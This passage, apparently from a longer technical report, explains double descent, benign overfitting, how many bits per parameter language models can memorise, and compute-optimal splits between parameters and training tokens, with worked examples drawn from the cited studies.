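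The result reverses if the researcher knows which predictors matter. Belkin and colleagues also considered 100 predictors of steadily declining importance, added strongest first. With the same signal, noise and sample size, the formula gives the lowest error, 0.12, at about 14 predictors. That is less than three observations per parameter, but the error is under a fifth of the full model's. A clinician who considers a patient's age and smoking before considering the day of the operation is in a similar position, so small models suit medicine better than they suit problems with thousands of weak predictors.

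In this example, adding parameters makes up for only part of a shortage of data, and adding data would help far more. With 400 observations instead of 40, the model with all 100 predictors would have an error of 0.053, close to the floor of 0.04.

Hastie and colleagues found a more favourable case, in which 20 hidden factors determine the outcome and each predictor is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. Adding predictors gives the model more measurements of the same 20 factors, and the measurement errors average out. The prediction error keeps falling as p grows beyond n and is lowest when p is far larger than n.

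### Fitting noise without much harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked in general when a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on how much the predictors vary in each direction, where a direction is a weighted combination of predictors. Rank the directions by variance. The first k are strong, and the rest form a tail of weak ones. Up to a constant factor, the error from noise is

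σ² × (k/n + n/R)

where R is the square of the tail's total variance divided by the sum of its squared variances. If all the tail directions have the same variance, R is simply their number. The cut-off k is the smallest one for which the tail's total variance, divided by its largest single variance, exceeds a fixed multiple of n.

In an invented example with 100 observations, five directions have variance 1 and 100,000 have variance 0.0001. Then k is 5, R is 100,000 and the noise error is about 0.05σ² + 0.001σ² = 0.051σ². An ordinary regression on the five strong directions alone would have a noise error of 0.053σ². The model has 100,005 parameters and fits every observation exactly, noise included, but it predicts about as well as a model with five. It fits the noise using the weak directions, which hardly affect predictions for new cases.

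The weak directions also act as a mild penalty on the strong ones, shrinking their weights by about 9 per cent in this example. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) calls this effect self-induced regularisation.

These conditions are hard to meet. The tail must have many directions to spread out the noise, but its total variance must stay small compared with n, or the shrinkage will destroy the signal. For predictors with infinitely many directions and fixed variances, Bartlett and colleagues found that the variances must decline almost exactly in proportion to 1/k, with a logarithmic correction that keeps their sum finite. A decline in proportion to 1/k^1.1 is too fast. The conditions are looser when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample. The variances can then decline rapidly, provided the predictors also contain a small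 amount of random variation in every direction.

The theory also assumes that the true relationship is linear. According to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), if it is not, the minimum-norm fit generally fails to approach the best linear prediction, even when the predictors' variances meet all the conditions. Harmless overfitting therefore depends on the data and the fitting method, and a very large number of parameters is not enough to produce it.

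### Removing the peak with a penalty

Much of the trouble near p = n comes from using no explicit regularisation. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the squared errors that the fit minimises. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with independent Gaussian predictors of equal variance, the best choice of λ removes the peak entirely. The best λ is p × σ² divided by the signal, whatever the number of observations. The added error is then the average of

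the sum over all directions of σ² / (g² + λ)

where g measures how much the training data vary along each direction. Without the penalty and with p below n, each term would be σ²/g², and a single direction with g close to zero would make the sum explode. With the penalty, no denominator can be smaller than λ. The rest of the proof is short. An additional observation can never reduce any g, so no term in the sum can grow.

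In the example with 100 observations and a signal of 5σ², the best λ at 100 parameters is 20. The formula then gives an added error of about 1.6σ² at 90 parameters, 1.8σ² at 100 and 2.0σ² at 110. Without the penalty, the corresponding values are 10σ², infinity and 11.6σ². The added error with the penalty is still well above the 0.11σ² found at ten observations per parameter, but it rises gradually as observations per parameter fall.

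Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, with this kind of tuning and a fixed number of observations, larger models are never worse among models whose inputs are random combinations of a fixed set of predictors. Without tuning, adding data can increase the error. A model with 100 parameters and a signal of 5σ² has an added error of 3.5σ² with 50 observations and 10.5σ² with 90, because the extra observations bring it closer to the peak.

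The proofs do not extend to all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two predictors, one reliable and one rare but extremely noisy, in which the error of the best-tuned model rises slightly when the sample grows from one observation to two. The noisy predictor needs a heavy penalty and the reliable one a light penalty, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. They conjectured that tuned ridge regression always improves with more data when the predictors are Gaussian but have unequal variances, and checked this numerically but did not prove it.

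An analyst cannot calculate the best λ directly because the signal and noise are unknown. Hastie and colleagues showed that choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on observations left out of the fit, does as well as the ideal choice in large samples. In small samples, shrinkage can still be badly estimated, as Riley warned. The best penalty can also be zero, as in the example with 20 hidden factors when predictors far outnumber observations, because the surplus predictors already have the effect of a penalty.

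### Counting effective parameters

If a model with 100,005 parameters can behave like one with five, the parameter count is a poor measure of complexity. Statisticians have long used "effective parameters" instead. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar adapted this measure to predictions on new cases in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023).

Their measure covers any method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. It is the sum of the squared weights for each new case, averaged over new cases and multiplied by n. With 100 training cases, a model that always predicts the average outcome gives each case a weight of 1/100, and so has one effective parameter. A model that copies the outcome of the most similar training case has 100, and one that averages the five most similar cases has 20. For least squares, the measure equals n times the error from noise in units of σ². In the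 table's example, this gives 11 effective parameters for the model with 10 parameters, 1,000 for the model with 90, and 11 again for the model with 1,000.

Curth and colleagues used this measure to reinterpret the 2019 experiments by Belkin and three co-authors that made double descent widely known. They argue that the horizontal axis in those experiments changes meaning at the peak. For decision trees, Belkin's team first added parameters by growing a single tree until it could grow no further, and then by averaging more and more trees. Growing a tree makes it more sensitive to noise, whereas averaging trees makes the result less sensitive.

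In linear regression, the switch between ways of adding parameters is hidden. Curth and colleagues proved that a minimum-norm fit with p above n is the same as fitting n weights to n combined predictors, which the method constructs without using the outcomes. Parameters beyond n only improve those combinations. By switching earlier from one way of adding parameters to the other, they could move the peak away from p = n, remove it or create several. When they plotted error against effective parameters instead of raw ones, the second descent became part of the classical U-shaped curve, in which error falls and then rises with complexity.

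The reinterpretation doesn't change the original finding that the larger models predicted better, but it explains less than it may seem to. For least squares, the effective parameter count is the error from noise, rescaled, so it necessarily tracks that part of the error and leaves out the error from lost signal. For example, the models with 10 and 1,000 parameters both have 11 effective parameters, but their added errors are 0.11σ² and 4.6σ².

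Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, used a related measure and got two similar U-shaped curves, one on each side of the peak, rather than a single curve. Their measure gives the larger model about 56 effective parameters instead of 11, because it accounts for the exact fit to the training data as well as the sensitivity of new predictions. The ratio of data to complexity is therefore still meaningful in linear regression, and a low ratio still reduces accuracy, but the complexity term depends on the fitting method, the data and the definition used.

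### Old inputs and new inputs

The second descent surprised people partly because classical statisticians often studied "in-sample" error, where the inputs are the same as in training and only the noise in the outcomes is new, as when an agricultural trial repeats the same fertiliser doses on the same plots. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, distinguishes this from error on new cases.

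A model that fits its training data exactly predicts the old outcome for each old input. If new outcomes are observed at the same inputs, the old and new outcomes each contain independent noise with variance σ², so the average squared difference between them is 2σ². This in-sample error is the same for every model that fits exactly, however many parameters it has, so it cannot descend a second time. Curth confirmed this with 100 training cases and a growing number of predictors. The in-sample error followed the textbook U and then stayed flat, while the error on new inputs fell, rose and fell again.

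This matters in practice when inputs recur. If a hospital records only an age band and whether the patient smokes, many new patients will have the same inputs as old ones, and a model that fits the old outcomes exactly will carry their noise into its predictions for the new patients. For such data, the older warnings against an exact fit still apply.

### How far this carries over to language models

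The formula does not directly apply to language models, because tokens are not independent observations and nobody knows how the parameters of a large network translate into effective ones. If every token were independent and every parameter a separate direction, the formula would put a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter well below the peak, with an added error of about 5 per cent of the noise.

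Linear regression and neural networks are mathematically linked, but only in a narrow case. Hastie and colleagues explain that if training barely changes a network's weights from their random starting values, a regime called lazy training, the network behaves like a linear regression on a fixed set of features. Outside that regime, a network learns its features from the data, which they caution could significantly change the results. A language model that learned no features would be of little use, so the exact formulas for linear regression apply poorly to useful language models.

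The theory also mostly concerns squared error in predicting a single number, whereas language models predict probabilities over a vocabulary. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* describes the understanding of problems beyond well-specified linear regression as "far less developed", even for linear models that choose between categories.

The linear results weaken the data-wall argument's claim that a larger model needs proportionally more data. In regression with a well-chosen penalty, a larger model can improve on the same data, though by an amount that depends on the structure of the predictors. The results cannot be used to calculate how much a larger language model would improve on the same text. They also cannot be used to estimate the computation required, since the formulas assume that the fit runs to completion. Nakkiran and colleagues list as an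 open question why large neural networks so often improve steadily with more data even without carefully tuned regularisation.

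## Experiments that enlarge a network while its data stay fixed

The linear theory predicts the worst error where a model has about one parameter for each value it must fit. Researchers have checked this in neural networks by training larger and larger networks on the same examples and measuring their error on new ones.

### Handwritten digits

The best-known of these experiments are in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018), whose decision-tree results Curth and colleagues reinterpreted. Belkin's team trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, so a network with H hidden units has 795H + 10 parameters.

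For each image the network outputs ten numbers, ideally 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, so it has 40,000 values to fit. The error on new digits peaked at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), or about ten per image, and fell again in larger networks. With two classes and a single output, the same reasoning would put the peak at about one parameter per image, so the number of parameters per image at the peak depends on the number of classes.

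They also tested a simpler design that leaves the first layer at its random starting values and fits only the output weights. With 10,000 images, the model with 10,000 random features could not classify new digits at all, while models with many more features did better than the best smaller model.

A weakness of the first experiment is that Belkin's team changed how they set the starting weights partway through. To help the smaller networks train, they started each one from the trained weights of the previous, slightly smaller one, but at the 40,000 mark they switched to random starting weights. In *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure with 4,200 digits and moved the switch. The second descent moved with it, and when they never switched, the error did not come down again. A network that inherits weights has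 in effect trained for much longer, so switching to random weights acts like suddenly introducing early stopping.

This casts doubt on the main plot, but less on the phenomenon itself. Belkin's team also ran the series with random starting weights for every network, and the peak was noisier but still clear. Other researchers have since found the peak in networks that were all trained from scratch.

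*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern back about three decades further, to work by Manfred Opper. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most people missed it because the peak covers a narrow range of model sizes, and because developers usually stop training once the error on held-out examples stops improving, which prevents the exact fit that causes the peak.

### Wrong labels and longer training

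Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in the kinds of network then in use. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They also trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, to translate German into English and English into French. They enlarged each network by widening its layers and trained every size on the same long schedule, 4,000 epochs for many of the classifiers.

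In many runs, Nakkiran's team deliberately corrupted the training labels. With 15 per cent label noise, about 7,500 of the CIFAR-10 photographs carry a wrong category, chosen at random before training starts. A network can learn these only by memorising them one at a time. Noise made the peak much more prominent. With correct labels, the error on CIFAR-10 levelled off around the critical size, and OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a plain-language summary of the work, describes the peak without noise as "smaller and easy to miss". But a peak did appear without noise in the CIFAR-100 classifiers and in the translation models. The team think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the data and what the model can represent, and that random labels are just a convenient way to create one.

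The peak came where the network could only just fit its training data, not at a fixed number of examples per parameter. That point moved to larger networks when the researchers added wrong labels, added examples, or trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the photographs. Longer training has the opposite effect, because a network can fit more examples in more epochs. A single large network can therefore pass through the peak as it trains. When some of the training labels were wrong, its error on new photographs fell, rose and fell again.

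To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define a network's "effective model complexity" as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error when trained in a given way. Test error peaks where this number matches the size of the training set. The definition explains the results but does not work as a planning rule, because the only way to find the number is to train the network. The researchers also say they have no principled way to decide what counts as "almost no error" and do not fully understand what determines the width of the region around the peak.

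Most sizes of the translation model did better with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, but some intermediate sizes did worse because the larger training set had moved the peak in test error onto them. For one family of image classifiers, quadrupling the data made no difference over one range of sizes.

When Nakkiran's team stopped training at the best moment, they never saw extra data increase test error. The peak in test error as models grew usually disappeared too, although it remained in one set of CIFAR-100 classifiers.

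### How much a network can store

For a language model, fitting every example exactly would mean storing its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. Ordinary text is a poor test because a model can predict much of it without having seen it. They therefore generated random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. One string doesn't help to predict another, so a model can predict them well only by memorising them.

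The measurement relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to the next token, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token chosen at random from 2,048 takes 11 bits, so an unseen string of 64 tokens takes 704. If the trained model gives every correct token in a string a probability of one quarter, that string takes only 128 bits, so the model must contain the other 576. The sum of these savings over all the training strings is the total the model has memorised.

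The researchers trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on more and more strings. Each model's total rose until it reached a ceiling. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

The ceiling was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. The slope of the fitted line is 3.64, and the average across models is 3.51, with a range of 2.9 to 3.9. (One sentence in the paper gives the capacity of a model with 8 million parameters as only about 3.6 million bits, which contradicts the paper's own table and is probably a misprint.) The models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. Switching to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83.

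Other experiments give different values. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits per parameter for models that learned invented facts, provided they saw each fact about a thousand times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies Morris's method to random labels and gets about 0.8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished language model.

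*Physics of Language Models* also gives evidence on how to count parameters in a mixture of experts. A model with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters on any one token, but its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of a dense model with the same total. The total count is therefore a much better guide to storage capacity than the active count.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to these estimates in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They argue that earlier studies, including Morris's, trained and tuned their models too little. They gave one-layer transformers up to 49,920 random facts, searched widely for the best training settings and allowed up to 40,000 passes over the data. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, far more slowly than a fixed number of bits per parameter would imply.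 However, this measure leaves out the embedding table, which has a row of parameters for every entity and relation and grew with the data. The experiment suggests that capacities could be higher than Morris found, but not that they are unlimited.

### Why a language model cannot store its training text

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

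The training text is harder to measure. A token takes about 32 bits as plain characters, but a model that has learned the language needs to store only the part it could not have predicted. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to the losses of six small models and estimated that the loss would level off at 2.365 with unlimited computation. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts this to 3.4 bits per token. Fifteen trillion tokens then contain about 51 trillion bits, or 6.4 terabytes, which is close to the 7 terabytes that Morris and colleagues quote for the same text.

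The second column of the table applies the same steps to a larger, invented model at the compute-optimal ratio for dense models.

| | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 1,875 | 20 |
| Storage capacity | 3.6 gigabytes | 450 gigabytes |
| Information in the text | 6.4 terabytes | 8.5 terabytes |
| Text divided by capacity | about 1,800 | about 19 |

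Neither model comes close to being able to hold its text, even under more generous assumptions. If all text were as predictable as the code in OpenAI's published loss series, at about 1.3 bits per token, it would still be nearly 700 times the smaller model's capacity. Even if Basareh's team are right that capacity is higher than 3.6 bits per parameter, a parameter stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits. At that limit, the text would still be 400 times the smaller model's capacity and four times the larger one's.

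These are averages, and a model can still memorise particular passages. Morris's team found that passages with the rarest words tended to be the most memorised. One model trained on mostly English text could reproduce a whole sequence of Japanese from its first token. Facts also take up much less room than the sentences that express them. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

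### The peak in language models

Morris's team repeated their experiment with real web text, cut into 64-token sequences. They kept each model fixed and increased the data, the reverse of Belkin's procedure. Loss on held-out text rose as the data approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. Loss peaked at around 100,000 sequences, or 6.4 million tokens, depending on the size of the model. They tentatively suggest that a model that cannot memorise each sequence separately has to rely on patterns that many sequences share.

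Double descent occurs in language models, but only where the information in the training text roughly equals the model's capacity. At 3.4 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, this is about one token per parameter.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that practitioners need not worry about double descent. They point out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, such as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, or of image models. They offer two reasons: the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity, as Curth and colleagues argued, and developers nearly always regularise, either explicitly or through early stopping and the randomness of training on small batches, which should remove the peak.

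The second reason fits the earlier evidence well. Tuned penalties remove the peak in linear regression, and early stopping removed nearly all of it in the Nakkiran experiments. Another reason, from the storage arithmetic, may matter more. A developer who follows the compute-optimal ratio trains on about 19 times as much information as the model can store, and so never gets near the peak, with or without regularisation. Belkin's team had made a similar point about ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand categories. Fitting it exactly would take roughly a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it had, so the team thought the old U-shaped curve described those networks better.

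Work from 2026 has not overturned this. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the phenomenon to image-generating networks, but not to language models. The nearest result for text comes from Chudnovsky's team, who trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text. A tenth of each model's training tokens came from a pool of documents that it saw repeatedly. The team varied this from a few repeats of a large pool to thousands of repeats of a tiny one. Held-out loss peaked between these extremes, at 1.0 to 4.2 per cent above that of a model that saw no repeats. Linear regression with duplicated observations produced the same kind of hump, which connects the result to the theory of double descent.

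It is a different hump from Morris's, though. For the largest model, the most harmful pool was about 4.5 million tokens, which contain some 15 million bits, far too few to fill the model's capacity of about 1.2 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues also gave larger models more text, so their experiment cannot show whether a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same text. An experiment with oversized language models and only 200 million tokens, covered below with the work on repeated text, tests that more directly.

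### What remains of a minimum ratio

Double descent contradicts the idea that every model needs some fixed minimum of data per parameter. One of Nakkiran's image classifiers has 1.56 million parameters, or 31 for every training photograph in CIFAR-10, and it classifies more than 90 per cent of new photographs correctly. Under a rule of ten examples per parameter, it would have needed more than 15 million photographs. The ratio at which test error peaks isn't fixed either, because it changes with the training time, the labels and the number of classes. A developer whose network is at the peak can reduce the error by enlarging the network, which the rule would forbid.

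Data still matter for large models. Away from the peak, more examples improved Nakkiran's models at every size. In Belkin's experiments with random features, one can directly calculate the predictions of a model with infinitely many features. That model was more accurate than any finite one but still made mistakes. Since no more parameters could be added, only more images or a different method could have reduced the error further.

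The good results past the peak are also weak evidence about frontier language models, which are too small relative to their training data to reach it. A developer with 15 trillion tokens would need a model of about 14 trillion parameters to store them all. Below that size, the old U-shaped curve is the better guide, so enlarging a model while training it on the same text can eventually make it worse.

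## Experiments that split a computing budget between parameters and fresh text

When text is plentiful, the usual limit on training is computing power. Developers know roughly how many chips they will have and for how long, and they can normally do only one full-size training run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget they must choose between a larger model trained on less text and a smaller model trained on more.

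### How a sweep works

To choose the split for a large computing budget, researchers run a sweep, in which they train many small models, find the best split at each small budget and extrapolate to the large one. In the most influential sweep, reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

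A budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, a two-billion-parameter model on 50 billion or a four-billion-parameter model on 25 billion. Hoffmann's team trained models of different sizes at each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had too little training. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, drew a line through the nine lowest points and extended it to larger budgets. The budget they were interested in was nearly 200 times the largest one they had tested this way.

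They checked the answer with two other methods. In one, they trained each model size for four different durations and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 budgets. In the other, they fitted a single formula to all the runs.

No run processed the same text twice, and the software computes the loss on each batch before the model trains on it. The training loss is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text.

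### The formula and the best split

The formula, or scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. The exponents a and b set how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

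In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. Unlimited parameters and text would remove only 0.157 of that loss.

To find the best split, consider a small change. Adding 1 per cent to N lowers the loss by about 0.01 × a × A/N^a, and adding 1 per cent to D lowers it by about 0.01 × b × B/D^b. Both changes cost the same, 1 per cent more computing. If one saving were larger, the developer could reduce the loss by moving computing towards it, so at the best split the savings are equal:

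a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Combining this with the budget C = 6ND gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((a−b)/(a+b))

The best ratio is therefore constant only if a equals b. It rises with the budget if a is larger and falls if b is larger. With Besiroglu's constants, the exponent is −0.025, so the ratio falls by about 6 per cent for each tenfold increase in the budget. At 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the best model has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter.

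### From large models to long training

The first influential study of this split, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), favoured large models. Led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, it covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It concluded that, for a computing budget C, the best number of parameters N grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27. For each tenfold increase in the budget, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter would fall by nearly two thirds.

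Over the next two years, developers made much larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was trained on about one token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of parameters, N, should grow with training compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 or C^0.46, depending on the method, so parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportions. They predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and this ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

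The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different mixture of text. It was the only comparison at that scale, but the sweep of smaller models supported the same conclusion. In a direct test at 10²¹ operations, a model of the size Hoffmann's team recommended clearly beat one of the size Kaplan's team recommended.

### Why the two studies disagreed

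Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss when this schedule ends at about the same time as training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every model and took the losses for shorter training from partway through long runs. Those losses were higher than short runs with schedules matched to their length would have achieved.

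This error makes extra tokens look more valuable than they are, which inflates b. A larger b sends more of any increase in the budget to parameters, because N grows as C^(b/(a+b)). When b is large, the loss from limited training shrinks quickly, so a few more tokens are enough to reduce it.

Most of the models Hoffmann's team tested had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

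A third cause is how the teams counted parameters. A language model's embedding table has a row of parameters for every token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan's team left this table out because the trends were cleaner without it. By their formula for model size, a model with 4 layers and a width of 512 has 12.6 million other parameters and 25.7 million in the table. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion other parameters and only 80 million in the table. Leaving out the table therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are and barely changes large ones. A given improvement in loss then seems to require a bigger increase in size, which lowers a and again favours spending the budget on parameters.

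*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) summarises two 2024 studies that measured this effect. Pearce and Song found that including embedding parameters raised the fitted a from 0.135 to 0.366. Porian and colleagues found that including output-layer parameters raised it from 0.072 to 0.152.

### Errors in the 2022 fit

Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the published constants in Hoffmann's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the rule of 20. They did not have access to the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from a published chart by converting each point's colour into a loss, then refitted the formula.

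They found that Hoffmann's team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the loss from limited training by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The team's fitting software had also stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and members of the team confirmed this. One sign of the problem was the confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on N, since an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

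The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods. However, for budgets of at least 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. It is also unclear whether the best ratio rises or falls as budgets grow. For each tenfold increase in the budget, it rises by about 22 per cent with Hoffmann's unrounded constants but falls by 6 per cent in the corrected fit. A constant ratio is well within the margin of error.

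Schaeffer and colleagues also noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by up to 15.2 per cent from those implied by the models' listed dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

### Estimates since 2022

More recent sweeps give different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes more than 500 models trained on 11 data sets, with budgets of up to about 10²² operations. The best ratio was typically 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as the budget grew and little difference between methods of selecting text. Meta's sweep for Llama 3 implied a higher ratio, about 37 at the scale of its largest model.

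One reason for such differences is that tokens vary in how much text they contain. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models that group raw bytes into segments, which let them vary the average segment length from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the number of parameters. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the best model for English had about 60 bytes of training text per parameter, whatever the segment length. If each segment counts as a token, that is 60 tokens per parameter with one-byte segments and 5 with twelve-byte segments. The results were similar for 320 models with conventional tokens.

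Llama 3's tokens average 4.57 bytes of English, so 60 bytes per parameter is about 13 tokens. This is close to the 10 to 12 in the 2025 study and below Chinchilla's 20. However, Limisiewicz's team left embedding parameters out of their main count, which raises their ratio slightly.

Bytes aren't a universal unit either. The best ratio was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian, whose letters take two bytes each in the standard encoding. When Limisiewicz's team doubled the length of English text with dummy bytes that carried no information, the best ratio rose from 62 to 91. It would have doubled to 124 if only information mattered and stayed at 62 if only bytes mattered.

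The ratio is also different for mixtures of experts. Figures read off published scaling curves suggest that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times the dense figure when one expert in eight is active, and about six times when one in thirty-two is active. If the dense figure is 20, that is about 60 and 120 tokens per active parameter, but only about 8 and 4 per total parameter, ignoring the parameters outside the experts. The likely reason is that inactive experts add capacity with almost no extra computation, so limited training becomes the larger source of loss.

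Estimates for mixture-of-experts models are less certain than those for dense models. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that an early study of such models trained them all on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's team had, and so may have underestimated the benefit of adding experts.

### What it costs to miss the optimum

The disagreement over the exact ratio is not very important, because the loss rises only slowly as the split moves away from the best one. The table applies Besiroglu's constants to Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The last column gives the share of that budget needed to reach the same loss with the best split.

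| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Budget needed at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 billion | 313 billion | 1.996 | 48% |
| 5 | 140 billion | 700 billion | 1.978 | 86% |
| 20 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 100% |
| 100 | 31 billion | 3.1 trillion | 1.981 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 billion | 9.9 trillion | 2.015 | 27% |

A developer who trains on between 5 and 100 tokens per parameter wastes less than a quarter of the computing budget. The waste is large only at the extremes, and a developer who followed the 2020 advice and used about one token per parameter would have wasted around half. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had already noted that models somewhat larger or smaller than the best size need little extra compute, even though its estimate of the best size was wrong.

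The same formula shows roughly how much a text shortage would limit improvement. Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens, no more text and ten times Chinchilla's computing budget, and uses all the extra computing for parameters. The model grows to 700 billion parameters, with 2 tokens per parameter, and the predicted loss falls by 0.045. With unlimited text and the best split, it would have fallen by 0.053, so the developer gets about 85 per cent of the improvement without any new text.

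Enlarging the model can lower the loss only to about 1.89, because the loss from limited training stays at 0.075 whatever the model's size. The constants are also uncertain. The standard error for B is more than half its value, and Besiroglu's fit works badly for runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. A modest text shortage would probably slow the improvement in loss gradually, but the formula is a poor guide to a severe one.

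### Training small models past the optimum

Many developers deliberately train far past 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. This ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

By Besiroglu's formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, can match Chinchilla's predicted loss if it trains on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 tokens per parameter. Its training takes 30 per cent more computation than Chinchilla's. But the smaller model uses about 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations on every token it processes for users, so the savings offset the extra training computation after about 2.5 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, they would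 reach that total in 25 days.

By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla, however much text it was trained on. Training past the optimum uses more text, 2.6 times as much in this example. Part of the demand for text therefore comes from developers who want models that are cheap to run, and that part would shrink if text became expensive.

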